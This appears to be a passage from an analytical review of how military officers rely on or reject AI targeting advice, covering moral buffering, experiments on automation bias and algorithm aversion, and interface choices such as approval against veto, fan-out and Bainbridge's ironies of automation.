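People who approve a decision shaped by a machine's advice may feel less responsible for the result. In 2006 the engineer Mary Cummings called this effect moral buffering. An interface distances operators from the people they harm, and operators may come to treat the decision as the computer's.

*Socio-cognitive biases in folk AI ethics and risk discourse* (Laakasuo, Herzon and colleagues, 2021) describes a civilian case that fits this account. In 2017 United Airlines needed to remove a passenger from an overbooked flight, and software chose which one. No staff member questioned the choice, and the passenger suffered a concussion and lost a tooth during the removal. Laakasuo and colleagues suspect that staff treated the software as a rational authority. They acknowledge that a rigid company hierarchy could also explain the obedience, so the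 case illustrates moral buffering but does not prove that it happened.

Laakasuo and colleagues argue more broadly that people have no ready mental category for AI. It seems to act for itself, as an animal or a person does, but it is also a manufactured tool. People may credit it with authority if they think of it as an agent, or assume that it does only what its programmers intended if they think of it as a tool. Either assumption gives an officer an excuse not to question a recommendation. They also point out that people find it more acceptable to kill one person to save another by pressing a button than with their own hands, which suggests that acting through a device weakens the sense of having killed someone.

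Some experiments support buffering, including the one in a simulated cockpit, where automation weakened people's sense of control. Gall and Stanton had 31 people guide aircraft past a danger zone with an AI teammate, whose uniform showed a rank above, equal to or below their own. Participants took more of the blame for failures when the teammate looked human and had a low rank. An assistant that seems to outrank its operator may therefore be a better buffer. But the sample was small, and the task was a half-hour game in which nobody could be harmed.

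When an automated system fails, people can blame the nearest human, even if that person had little control over the failure. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) calls this person a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, while the human in an automated system absorbs blame, which protects the technology and the organisation that chose it. Elish's examples include the pilots of Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected.

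Moral buffering concerns the responsibility that operators feel, and the crumple zone concerns the blame that others assign to them, so both can affect the same officer. Suppose software marks a farm lorry as a rocket launcher, and an officer approves the strike after ten seconds, feeling that the system has already made the decision. A stronger sense of responsibility might have led the officer to take a second look. A month later, investigators find the officer's name on the approval but no single name attached to the choice of software, the ten-second limit or the missing video feed, so the officer receives most of the blame.

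How often this happens is uncertain. Kneer and Christen's participants partly excused the humans who worked with an autonomous weapon, the reverse of what Elish's idea predicts. But they were members of the public judging a fictional case, while the people running a military inquiry have formal duties to assign and an institution to protect. If people blame a pilot more for cancelling a strike than for launching it, as Malle's results suggest, an officer who rejects a recommendation may fear worse consequences than one who approves it. That fear would encourage officers to approve recommendations even when they have doubts.

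### Whether the objection is a bias

These studies give some support to critics of the demand for human control. Participants preferred a computer with a 95% success rate to a doctor with 75% when they saw both, but gave the computer no credit for its accuracy when they saw it alone. A considered principle shouldn't depend on how a researcher presents the question. Much of the opposition to autonomous drones also disappeared once people learned that the drones were less likely to hit civilians. For many, the apparent moral objection may be a factual belief that machines make more mistakes, which may be wrong or become wrong as the technology improves.

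Defenders can reply that a principle doesn't have to be absolute. Someone may believe lying is wrong and still lie to save a life. A person can likewise think machines should not kill and still accept an autonomous drone when the alternative is more dead civilians. Leveringhaus makes the same allowance in the argument from mercy.

People can also reasonably object to a machine's decision that turns out well. A judge who decides a case by tossing a coin acts wrongly even if the verdict is correct. If how a decision is made matters morally, people should give CompNet a low rating even after a successful strike, as they did.

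Showing that the objection comes from a belief about the machine's mind doesn't refute it either. Participants thought that CompNet could not feel, which matched the researchers' description of a computer without compassion. The disagreement is about whether a decision to kill requires feeling. The dignity argument assumes that it does, and a rating scale can't settle the question. The opposition among active-duty troops also makes it harder to attribute the objection to ignorance of war, although soldiers might have professional reasons to dislike weapons that replace them.

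Polls differ in how many people appear to hold a firm principle. In a 2020 multi-country Ipsos survey cited by Rosendorf and colleagues, 66% of opponents agreed that delegating lethal decisions to machines would cross a moral line, and 42% worried about technical failures. When Americans in the drone experiment explained their choice in their own words, they mentioned errors far more often. People may readily agree with a moral statement they would not have thought of themselves.

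*Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a survey in nine countries, tries to isolate principled opposition to autonomous weapons. It asks whether machines should ever make life-and-death decisions without human control, whether autonomous weapons violate fundamental ethical norms, and whether using them is morally unacceptable. The paper acknowledges that these questions are less suited to detecting opposition that depends on results. Someone who objects to the weapons on all three questions might still change their mind on learning that they kill fewer civilians.

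In the drone experiment, about a third of participants still chose the human pilot when the pilot was much more likely to hit civilians. Some of them may have disbelieved or misread the figures, but the rest seem to hold something like a principle. Most of the others started with a strong preference for the human pilot but dropped it in response to evidence. This preference is a bias only if they keep believing that machines make more errors after seeing good evidence to the contrary, or if they condemn an autonomous drone while accepting a torpedo that also finds its own target.

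Rosendorf and colleagues warn that a case for a ban based on malfunctions may win support now but would lose it if the weapons became more accurate than people. They advise campaigners to argue as well that automated killing is wrong in itself. Appealing to dignity may not be the best way to do so, since 71% of the Americans they surveyed saw no difference in dignity between death by an autonomous drone and death by a remote-controlled one. More respondents saw an ethical difference, with 41% calling the autonomous killing less ethical.

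## Experiments on AI advice in simulated decisions to use force

People who say that machines should not choose targets may still accept a machine's advice about a target. Five experiments have tested this by having people make simulated military decisions with advice or intelligence from AI, and a survey experiment has examined what would make senior officers trust AI in a war. The results look contradictory. Civilians usually gave up their own judgment when a robot disagreed with them. Israeli military personnel were less willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from AI, and Australian trainee officers made much the same decisions whatever the software displayed.

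Research on civilian decisions is similarly split. Dietvorst and colleagues found algorithm aversion, but Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) reported in *Algorithm appreciation* that people prefer algorithmic to human judgment.

### A robot that guessed

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, built a simple drone warfare simulation and ran it with 135 university students, then online with 423 American adults. Each of the 12 trials began with eight aerial pictures of buildings, shown for 0.65 seconds each. A tick over a picture marked enemies, and a tilde marked civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, and participants answered again, then chose whether to fire a missile.

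To make the stakes vivid, the researchers showed participants pictures of civilians, including children, and of the devastation after a drone strike. They also explained that sparing enemies would lead to civilian deaths, so participants could not avoid harm by never firing. The robot introduced itself as fallible and told participants that the decisions were theirs. It could not process the pictures, and it disagreed with each participant in half of the trials, whether their answer was right or wrong.

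When the robot disagreed, the students changed their identification in 58.3% of trials and the online group in 67.3%. When it agreed, both groups kept their answer about 98% of the time. The students' first answers were right in 72.1% of trials, but only 53.8% of their final answers were right after a disagreement. In the online group, accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%, which is below the 50% expected by chance. Participants changed their decisions to fire about as often as their identifications. They switched more readily from enemy to civilian than from civilian to enemy, so they seem to have taken the simulated deaths seriously.

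The robot's appearance made little difference. A life-size robot in the room was no more persuasive than the same robot on a screen. Online, participants deferred in 67.9% of disagreements with a humanlike robot, 68.9% with a talking machine, and 65.1% with a machine that displayed its opinion in a text box. Removing humanlike features from targeting software would therefore probably do little to prevent this kind of deference.

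### Friend or enemy aircraft

Participants in the robot experiment could check the robot's opinion only against their memory. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, used a task that allowed some checking. They surveyed 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants judged from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own country's forces or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they identified ten more aircraft. They had either 10 or 7 seconds for each aircraft and could not see all of its features clearly.

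In most rounds, an adviser, either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, then gave an opinion, and participants could change their answer. Participants read that the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was "still undergoing testing". The researchers decided at random whether each opinion would be right, so these descriptions were unrelated to the quality of the advice.

People changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. Random advice contradicts people about half the time, so they switched in at most about 46% of disagreements, less often than in the robot experiment. They switched about 3 percentage points more often in the harder rounds and less than 2 points more often when the adviser was well tested. People who had done better during practice switched less. People followed the human analyst more often than the AI when the adviser was well tested, but followed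 the AI more often when the adviser was still in testing.

Horowitz and Kahn were mainly interested in how much people already knew about AI. People with the least knowledge and experience of AI were somewhat less likely to change their answer after its advice. The likelihood of changing an answer peaked at about the average level of both, then fell and levelled off. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it.

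If the researchers are right, a short introduction to AI could make officers too trusting, and a thorough one could correct this. But they did not assign anyone to learn about AI, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The curve also includes every change of answer, even changes from wrong to right.

### West Point cadets and the public

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets changed their answers in 14% of the rounds with advice, compared with 23% for the survey group. The cadets switched nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, but whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference. Neither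 the adviser's testing status nor its type had much effect on the survey group.

Kahn and colleagues measured automation bias only in the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to work out the right answer. They report that cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. They also report algorithm aversion in 44.4% of trials for cadets and 45.1% for the public, and conclude that aversion was much more common than automation bias in both groups.

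Both pairs of percentages are misleading because their denominators, 516 trials for the cadets and 1,592 for the public, match all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those where the advice was right. Automation bias could occur only when the advice was wrong, so the figures make it look about half as common as it was. A separate analysis in the paper covers only the trials with wrong advice and adjusts for differences between the groups. In that analysis, the rates are 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, so the cadets still did much better.

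The figures for aversion have a more serious problem. The AI was right in about half of the cadets' trials, or about 258. Kahn and colleagues count aversion in 229 trials, which would mean that cadets rejected correct advice about nine times out of ten. The count probably includes trials in which the advice matched the cadet's first answer. If a cadet correctly identifies an enemy aircraft and keeps that answer after the AI agrees, the cadet has not rejected the advice.

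| Measure | Cadets | Young public |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of all AI advice | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) |
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of wrong AI advice, adjusted | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| "Aversion", as a share of all AI advice | 44.4% (229 of 516) | 45.1% (718 of 1,592) |
| "Aversion", as a share of right AI advice, estimated | about 89% | about 90% |

If participants' first answers were right as often as in the practice rounds (77% of the time for the cadets and 52% for the public), cadets rejected about half of the right advice that contradicted them, and the public rejected about 80%. These estimates are too crude to rely on, particularly since the practice rounds had no time limit. But they show that the cadets may have been less averse to AI advice than the public, and that the published counts can't establish that aversion was the more common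 error. Kahn and colleagues note that their measure cannot distinguish distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

The cadets' lower rate of automation bias is better supported, but its cause is uncertain. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training in AI may have helped, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The cadets were better at the task to begin with. They also took the survey three years after the public did, when AI tools were far more familiar, and were volunteers from a single course who received a small grade bonus. The adjusted analysis controls for practice scores and AI background, but not for effort.

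The cadets' attitudes do suggest some discernment. They were more likely than the public to find AI exciting and more likely to call it dangerous. On balance, they disagreed that AI is more accurate than humans, while the young public agreed.

### A replica of a targeting system

Shandler, Gross and Shereshevsky's *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, uses the setup closest to a real targeting screen. Schneier (2026) reports in *AI for Military Support* that the researchers built a close copy of an AI decision-support system used in military targeting and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. They found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when the expected collateral damage was high. Adding explanations to the system's output reduced the aversion.

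The University of Haifa's project description, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, outlines a planned experiment in which personnel would assess intelligence about a target from either AI or human analysts, so that researchers could see which they deferred to more. According to Shereshevsky, participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers, but the gap disappeared when they had more detailed information. Shereshevsky reports no evidence of automation bias but cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

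This is good evidence that military personnel don't automatically defer to a computer more than to a colleague, but weaker evidence that they check what the computer recommends. Suppose officers approve 97% of the strikes that human analysts recommend and 92% of those that AI recommends, while barely reading the recommendations. The comparison would show aversion to AI, even though the officers approved nearly every strike.

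Approval rates also don't measure how well participants decided, or whether the AI's advice was good enough that refusing it counts as aversion. An officer who has some experience of human analysts but doesn't know how reliable a new system is has a reason to treat them differently. The gap closed when participants had more detail, which suggests that much of their reluctance came from missing information and less from a fixed dislike of machines. This doesn't show that the extra detail made their decisions more accurate.

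### Labels on a gunner's screen

In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested advice that appeared on the video image itself. The participants were 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy, nearly half of whom had taken a course in military ethics. Each trainee played a gunner using a remote-controlled weapon to protect soldiers on a reconnaissance mission. They watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds each, aiming with a mouse and clicking to shoot. The rules allowed them to shoot only after a "positive identification of hostile intent".

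In one set of clips, a person came out of a cabin and approached a soldier, carrying either a rifle or a camera. In the other, a person with a gun or a phone walked past. Some clips had boxes and labels like those of real object-recognition software. The labels were wrong in some clips, and the trainees knew that they could be.

The labels had no statistically significant effect on whether trainees made the right decision. Dobos and colleagues suggest that the trainees relied on what they saw rather than on the labels, perhaps because of the warning or because people prefer familiar sources of information. They point out that both optimists and pessimists about military AI tend to assume that soldiers will pay attention to it.

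The trainees often misjudged what they saw. If the paper's statistical model is an ordinary logit, its estimates for the sharper cabin clips imply that they decided correctly about 93% of the time when the person carried a rifle, but only about 29% of the time when the person carried a camera, which means they usually shot the person with the camera. A correct label might have prevented some of these mistakes, but there is no sign that it did.

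With 81 participants, however, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. The results for those camera clips are consistent with correct labels raising the share of right decisions from 29% to about 38%, or lowering it to about 22%. Either change would matter a great deal in a war, so the study does not show that labels are harmless or useless.

### What senior officers say they would trust

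Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. The other military samples consisted of cadets, trainees and Israeli personnel. Most of the officers Lushenko surveyed were between 36 and 55 years old, and the American armed forces draw their generals and admirals from this group. The officers read nine descriptions of a large war in which the US Army used a new AI technology, and rated their trust in it. The descriptions randomly varied features such as the AI's purpose, its precision, its degree of autonomy and how many civilians died. This method, a conjoint experiment, lets researchers estimate each feature's separate effect on trust.

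On a scale from 0 to 1, officers' trust averaged 0.59 for fully autonomous systems and 0.68 for systems that shared control with a person. It was 0.70 at the highest level of precision and 0.59 at the lowest. Civilian deaths had the largest effect, with trust falling to 0.47 when they were most numerous. Officers also trusted AI more for gathering intelligence than for strikes, and more under international regulation than without it.

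Officers trusted manually operated systems less than those with shared control, so more human involvement did not always increase trust. The average officer seems to have wanted a capable machine that a person can overrule. Some were more skeptical, including one who wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is."

This study measured attitudes, not reliance, because nobody in it received advice or made a decision with it. Attitudes and reliance can differ greatly, as with the cadets who said they distrusted a robot's morals and then followed its moral advice. Trust also fell when the AI caused many civilian deaths, but that is a sensible response to a bad result, not evidence of aversion.

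### Why the results differ

The five experiments that measured decisions put people in very different positions.

| Participants | What they could use to check the AI | What they knew about its reliability | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students and online adults with a robot | Memory of a symbol | It called itself fallible | Gave way in 58% and 67% of disagreements |
| Adults in nine countries | The visible parts of an aircraft, seen for 10 or 7 seconds | It was well tested or still in testing | Changed 23% of answers after advice |
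| West Point cadets | The same | The same | Changed 14% of answers after advice |
| Israeli military personnel | Intelligence about the target, in more or less detail | It was an AI system, not human officers | Approved fewer strikes than on human advice |
| Australian trainee officers | Video of the person and the object | Labels could be wrong | No detectable effect |

Differences in people's confidence in their own judgment probably explain much of the contrast. In the robot experiment, students who gave way had rated their confidence in their first answer at 49 out of 100 on average, while those who held firm had rated it at 66. The Australian trainees could see the person and the object, so they had little reason to consult a label. Hood (2023), in a monograph from the National Intelligence University, found a similar pattern with expertise: people who considered themselves non-experts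 accepted an AI agent's recommendations more readily, while self-described experts were reluctant to engage with the more sophisticated algorithms. Confidence did not guarantee accuracy, however, since some of the trainees shot people who were holding cameras.

Warnings alone don't explain the difference. People followed the robot despite its warning that it could be wrong, while the Australian trainees received a similar warning and may have discounted the labels because of it. People can respond to a warning by relying on their own judgment only if they have some evidence of their own. An officer who sees only the software's conclusion is in a position closer to that of the students with the robot.

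High stakes seem to make people more cautious about killing, and this can look like caution about AI. Participants in the robot experiment were more willing to withdraw an identification of enemies than an identification of civilians. The Israeli personnel were especially reluctant to rely on AI when many civilians might die. More caution is reasonable in such a case, but it should also apply to intelligence from people, unless the officer has reason to think the AI is less reliable. Imaginary stakes also have a limited effect. Participants who had seen pictures of civilians and of the devastation after a drone strike still deferred, in most disagreements, to a robot whose answers were guesses.

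Training is a plausible cause of the cadets' better results, though no study randomly assigned people to receive it. It could improve people's skill at the task, their knowledge of AI, or both, and each would require a different kind of course. Teaching cadets to recognise aircraft helps only with that task, while teaching them to ask how a system performed in testing might help with any software.

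The effect of time pressure is harder to isolate. The aircraft experiments combined shorter times with less visible features, so either could have caused the extra switching in harder rounds. In the robot experiment, participants had unlimited time to decide, but the picture on the screen no longer showed the symbol they needed. More time would help an officer only if there were more information to examine.

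Automation bias leads people to follow wrong advice, and algorithm aversion leads them to reject right advice, so the same person can make both mistakes. Treating the two as separate errors rather than opposites resolves some of the disagreement between studies. Someone who gives way in a random half of disagreements will follow half of the wrong advice and reject half of the right advice. Making this person more suspicious reduces the first error but increases the second. Reducing both requires the person to get better at telling good advice from bad. Participants in the robot experiment were slightly able to do this, since they gave way more often when their first answer had been wrong.

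A study that measures only one of the errors can therefore make a group look well or badly calibrated when it has only become more or less willing to change its mind. In the West Point experiment, a cadet who never switched would have scored zero for automation bias but would also have rejected every correct warning.

### Whether it was a mistake to follow the advice

Random advice doesn't warrant any reliance, but the participants didn't know it was random, so whether they reasoned badly depends on what they could have known.

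Suppose a person is right with probability *p* and an adviser with probability *q*, and their mistakes are unrelated. If the two disagree, the probability that the person is right is *p*(1 − *q*) / [*p*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*)*q*], so the person should switch only if the adviser is more accurate. The students with the robot were right 72% of the time. If the robot had been right 80% of the time, a student who disagreed with it would have been right only 39% of the time, and should have switched. If the robot guesses, *q* is 50%, and a student who disagrees with it still has a 72% chance of being right.

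The online participants rated the robot's ability at this task at 3.78 on a five-point scale and their own at 2.85. Given that belief, it was sensible to defer to the robot, but it is unclear whether the belief was justified. The robot had described itself as programmed to process this kind of picture, and nobody told participants whether any answer was right.

Six disagreements in 12 trials were poor evidence that the robot was guessing, although Holbrook and colleagues argue that people might have noticed something wrong with a robot that disagreed half the time. If a student was right 72% of the time, a robot with 80% accuracy would disagree with the student in about 37% of trials, and would do so six or more times out of 12 in about one session in four.

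The public in the aircraft experiments had even less reason to resist the AI's advice. Their average practice score was 2.65 out of 5, and guessing would produce 2.5. Someone who is no better than chance loses nothing by following advice that is also no better than chance, and may gain if the advice turns out to be good. Many had also just read that the AI had been tested extensively. The cadets were better at the task, so they had more to lose by giving up their own answers. Their sensitivity to the description of testing was also reasonable, although the description did not indicate the AI's accuracy in this experiment.

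These results are still worrying for armed forces, because an officer may be in the same position as the participants. An army that issues targeting software is vouching for it. The officer may never learn whether earlier strikes hit the right people, and may have no way to estimate the software's accuracy in a new city or against a new enemy. The officer could then reason sensibly from the available information and still approve bad strikes. A warning about automation bias would not help the officer work out how often the software is wrong.

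### Conditions that no experiment has reproduced

Participants in these experiments made at most about a dozen decisions, while an officer using targeting software may face hundreds in a day. None of the studies reproduces the resulting fatigue, or the boredom of reviewing a long series of sound recommendations. Lushenko acknowledges that the survey of senior officers did not simulate the sleep loss and anxiety of a real crisis.

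The advice in the robot and aircraft experiments was also wrong far more often than an army would tolerate, and rare mistakes may be harder to catch. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people make more errors of automation bias when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. If software is wrong once in 50 recommendations, an officer who reviews 300 in a day must find 6 mistakes among 294 valid targets. An experiment in which half of the advice is wrong may therefore underestimate how often that officer would miss a mistake.

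Kahn and colleagues could not test errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the system raised no alarm. In their aircraft task, the advice was always an explicit opinion about the object on the screen. A strike could kill a family in the next room that the software never detected, and an officer who is good at rejecting false claims about a target could still fail to notice them.

The experiments also leave out pressure from commanders. A superior may want more targets by the evening, or a standing procedure may require officers to accept the software's output above a certain score. Kahn and colleagues note that this kind of over-reliance would be an organisation's decision, not an individual's bias. It could cause the same deaths, and an officer who is perfectly calibrated in a laboratory might have no authority to prevent them. The closest any of these experiments came to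 social pressure was Holbrook's robot, which objected again if participants kept disagreeing with it.

Of these missing conditions, fatigue, the volume of decisions and a superior's impatience would probably make officers more likely to approve strikes, while fear of an inquiry and the knowledge that real people will die might make them more careful. The percentages from the experiments are therefore poor predictions of how often officers would approve a bad strike in a war. An exercise lasting several days, with rare planted errors, tired crews and a commander demanding results, would give a better estimate. It would have to include human advisers for comparison, because exhausted officers may also stop checking what their colleagues tell them.

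## Interface design: time, defaults, displays and tested remedies

Engineers and commanders decide months in advance how much of the work the software does, how long each review may take, what appears on the screen and what happens if the reviewing officer does nothing. A tired officer with 300 recommendations to review depends on those decisions. Researchers have studied such choices for decades in aviation and industry but have tested few of the proposed remedies on military tasks.

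### Levels of automation

In *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens divide a task into four parts: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each part to a different degree. The paper uses a ten-level scale for choosing and acting. The roboticist Noel Sharkey later proposed a five-level scale for weapons, which appears in *Staying in the loop* (2016).

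| Level on the ten-point scale | What the software does | Closest of Sharkey's levels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | 1: a person deliberates about a target before starting any attack |
| 2 and 3 | Offers all the options, or narrows them to a few | 2: software lists targets and a person chooses among them |
| 4 and 5 | Suggests one option, or carries it out if the person approves | 3: software selects a target and a person must approve it |
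| 6 | Acts unless the person vetoes the action within a limited time | 4: software selects a target and a person has limited time to veto it |
| 7 to 10 | Acts by itself, and informs the person afterwards, on request, when it sees fit or never | 5: software selects a target and attacks with no human involvement |

Sharkey accepts only the first two of the five levels of weapon control, and accepts a list of targets only if the person has the time and information to judge whether attacking each one is lawful and necessary. An ordinary human-in-the-loop system, in which a person approves a single suggested target, would fail this standard because, in Sharkey's view, it invites automation bias. A short veto period is worse, because the attack goes ahead if the person hesitates, whereas attackers are legally required to presume that a person is a civilian if there is doubt.

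Some evidence suggests that a single recommendation is riskier than help with analysis. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) cites a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, which found that automation bias tends to increase when software recommends a specific action. It also describes a flight simulation that Kathleen Mosier and colleagues ran in 1992. When an automated checklist advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire, 75% shut it down, compared with 25% of those using a traditional checklist.

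Leaving the choice to a person doesn't remove the risk, though. If software labels a farm lorry as a rocket launcher and recommends no action, the officer is free to decide, but the decision is based on false information. Both scales rank systems mainly by who chooses the action, but this error occurs earlier, in the analysis.

### Approval and veto

At level 5, which engineers call management by consent, the software acts only if the officer approves. At level 6, management by exception, it acts unless the officer vetoes the action in time.

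Cummings, Bruni and colleagues (2007), in *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, reviewed experiments on people supervising several drones and found conflicting results. In studies by Ruff and colleagues, people controlling up to four drones performed and understood the situation better when they had to approve each action. In other studies, this requirement overloaded people as their work increased, and they performed better with a veto instead. Dunlap and colleagues built a system in which operators could accept, reject or replace each proposed plan, but noticed that the operators had slipped into "automatically accepting the usually correct proposals". At higher levels of automation, the drones attacked more things that were not targets.

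Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005), in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, tested a human veto. Twelve people, nine of them air force officers or officer trainees, each supervised four simulated armed drones. They had 30 minutes to destroy 19 targets while their orders kept changing. Three people worked from a table of times and targets, three from a coloured timeline, and three from a timeline that also warned of busy periods and suggested delays. For the last three, the drones armed and fired automatically unless the person vetoed the action within a notice period of up to 30 seconds.

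The veto mode did best on several measures, but it also led to more cases in which a drone destroyed a friendly target. At the faster pace, people in this mode scored significantly higher than people who received suggestions, even though the score deducted points for wrong strikes. A commander who looked only at the total score could have missed the problem. The comparison is weak evidence because each mode had only three people. It also can't settle the choice between approval and veto, because Mitchell and colleagues left out level 5 (approval), which they considered too similar to level 6 (veto).

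An organisation can also create a default without changing the software. Jovchevski and colleagues point out that requiring operators to write a long justification whenever they depart from a recommendation makes agreeing the easier choice. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini add in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (2026) that an officer who overrides the software may be personally blamed if the override goes wrong, while an officer who follows it can blame the software. Asking for a reason whether operators accept or reject a recommendation would equalise the paperwork but slow every approval.

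### What a review achieves

In a hypothetical example, software recommends 1,000 strikes, of which 100 are wrong. An officer accepts 60% of the wrong recommendations and rejects 10% of the right ones. The officer approves 60 wrong strikes and 810 right ones, so 93.1% of the approved strikes are right, compared with 90% without review. The review prevents 40 wrong strikes but also rejects 90 valid targets.

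The small improvement follows from a simple rule:

right-to-wrong ratio after review = ratio before review × (share of right recommendations approved ÷ share of wrong ones approved)

Before the review, the ratio of right to wrong recommendations is 9 to 1. The officer approves 90% of the right ones and 60% of the wrong ones, so the ratio among approved recommendations is 1.5 times the original, or 13.5 to 1. If the officer approved right and wrong recommendations at the same rate, the review would not improve the accuracy of approved recommendations, however many the officer rejected.

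The next table varies the officer's acceptance of wrong recommendations. In every row, the officer still approves 810 right ones.

| Share of wrong recommendations accepted | Wrong strikes approved | Accuracy of approved strikes |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90 | 90.0% |
| 60% | 60 | 93.1% |
| 30% | 30 | 96.4% |
| 10% | 10 | 98.8% |

Accuracy can rise without reducing the number of wrong strikes if the number of recommendations also rises. If a better screen cuts officers' acceptance of wrong recommendations from 60% to 30%, and the army then doubles the number of recommendations to 2,000, officers will still approve 60 wrong strikes, though the army could truthfully report that its accuracy had risen to 96.4%.

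Careful review also takes a great deal of time.

| Time per recommendation | Hours for 1,000 | Officers needed to finish 1,000 in an eight-hour shift | Hours for 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 5.6 | 1 | 28 |
| 5 minutes | 83 | 11 | 417 |
| 20 minutes | 333 | 42 | 1,667 |

If spending five minutes on each recommendation instead of 20 seconds lowered acceptance of wrong recommendations from 60% to 30%, the army would spend 78 more hours to prevent 30 wrong strikes. Preventing each wrong strike would take about 2.6 hours of an officer's time, which seems worthwhile, but the army would still have to find ten more officers.

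The time could also be used for a second officer's review. If this officer checks the 870 approved recommendations and makes mistakes at the same rate as the first, but independently, 36 wrong strikes remain and accuracy rises to 95.3%. The benefit is smaller if both officers look at the same blurred picture, because they will tend to make the same mistakes.

The choice between approval and veto matters most when the officer has too little time to review every recommendation. Suppose the officer gets through only 600 of the 1,000, and the proportions stay the same. If each strike needs approval, 36 wrong strikes go ahead and the other 400 recommendations, 360 of them valid, wait. If strikes go ahead unless vetoed, the software also acts on those 400, including the 40 wrong ones, for a total of 76 wrong strikes.

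### How many systems one person can supervise

Armies would like one person to supervise many drones. Robotics researchers call the number that a person can operate at once the fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, measure a robot's autonomy by its neglect time, which is how long it can work usefully without attention. The time a person must spend on it before leaving it alone again is the interaction time. In its simplest form, the formula is:

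fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) ÷ interaction time

Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* relates the number of robots one person can supervise to how long a robot stays active and how long each interaction takes. If a drone can search for nine minutes and then needs one minute of attention, one person can supervise ten drones. If the person needs five minutes to examine each possible target, the number falls to 2.8, or two drones in practice.

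An army can therefore increase fan-out by shortening the review. The formula doesn't account for how carefully the operator reviews. Olsen and Goodrich want to reduce interaction effort only where this doesn't make the work less effective, and with weapons the interaction may be the only check on a strike.

It also assumes that only one drone needs the operator at a time. If three of them find something in the same minute, two have to wait. Mitchell and colleagues measured such delays and found that most of the waiting happened instead because operators had lost track of the situation and hadn't noticed that a drone needed attention. They concluded that the number of vehicles one person can supervise has a clear upper limit.

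*Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) found that the two most common models overestimate fan-out, the number of robots one operator can manage at once. Neglect time conflates how long a robot can manage alone with how long its operator thinks it can. Fan-out therefore depends partly on how well operators can predict the machine. An operator who wrongly believes that a drone is about to fail will keep checking it, and one who trusts it too much will return too late.

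The studies that Cummings and colleagues reviewed put the limit for one operator at between 2 and 12 vehicles. The estimate was 2 for small drones whose operator handled both navigation and sensors with the help of reliable automation, 5 for armed drones attacking air defences, and 12 for Tomahawk missiles that flew and navigated by themselves. These figures come from simulations nearly two decades old. More capable software should raise them where operators spend their time flying the vehicles, but less so where they spend it judging whether a target is lawful.

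### Bainbridge's ironies

Supervising even one good machine is difficult. Bainbridge (1983) explained why in *Ironies of Automation*, using examples from industrial plants and cockpits. Designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator an arbitrary collection of remaining tasks. One of these is usually to watch for rare failures, but even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on something where very little happens. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

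Skills also fade when people don't use them. An operator who has spent months only watching may have to take over when something has gone wrong and the task is harder than usual. Experienced plant operators used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking control, to get a feel for what the process was doing. An officer given 30 seconds to veto a target has no time to do this.

Bainbridge's most serious objection is that a person can't check a computer's reasoning in real time if the computer has replaced human judgment because it weighs more factors more quickly. The person can judge only whether the answer seems acceptable, which Bainbridge calls "an impossible task".

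Officers can check only some of targeting software's recommendations for themselves. An officer with good video can see whether a truck carries a rocket launcher without knowing how the software reached its answer. But if software marks a man as a fighter because of patterns in thousands of phone records, the officer may have nothing to look at and judge. More time would help only if it allowed someone to gather other evidence.

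Bainbridge suggests letting operators do the task by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator. If officers identified 50 of every 1,000 targets without software, at 20 minutes each, those 50 would take about 17 hours. Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may require the most spending on operator training.

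### What the screen shows

Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish weak automation bias, in which people follow software without consulting available evidence against it, from strong automation bias, in which they know of that evidence and follow the software anyway. A clearer display could reduce the weak form, but it may do little for an officer who sees hay bales on the truck and concludes that the software must be right.

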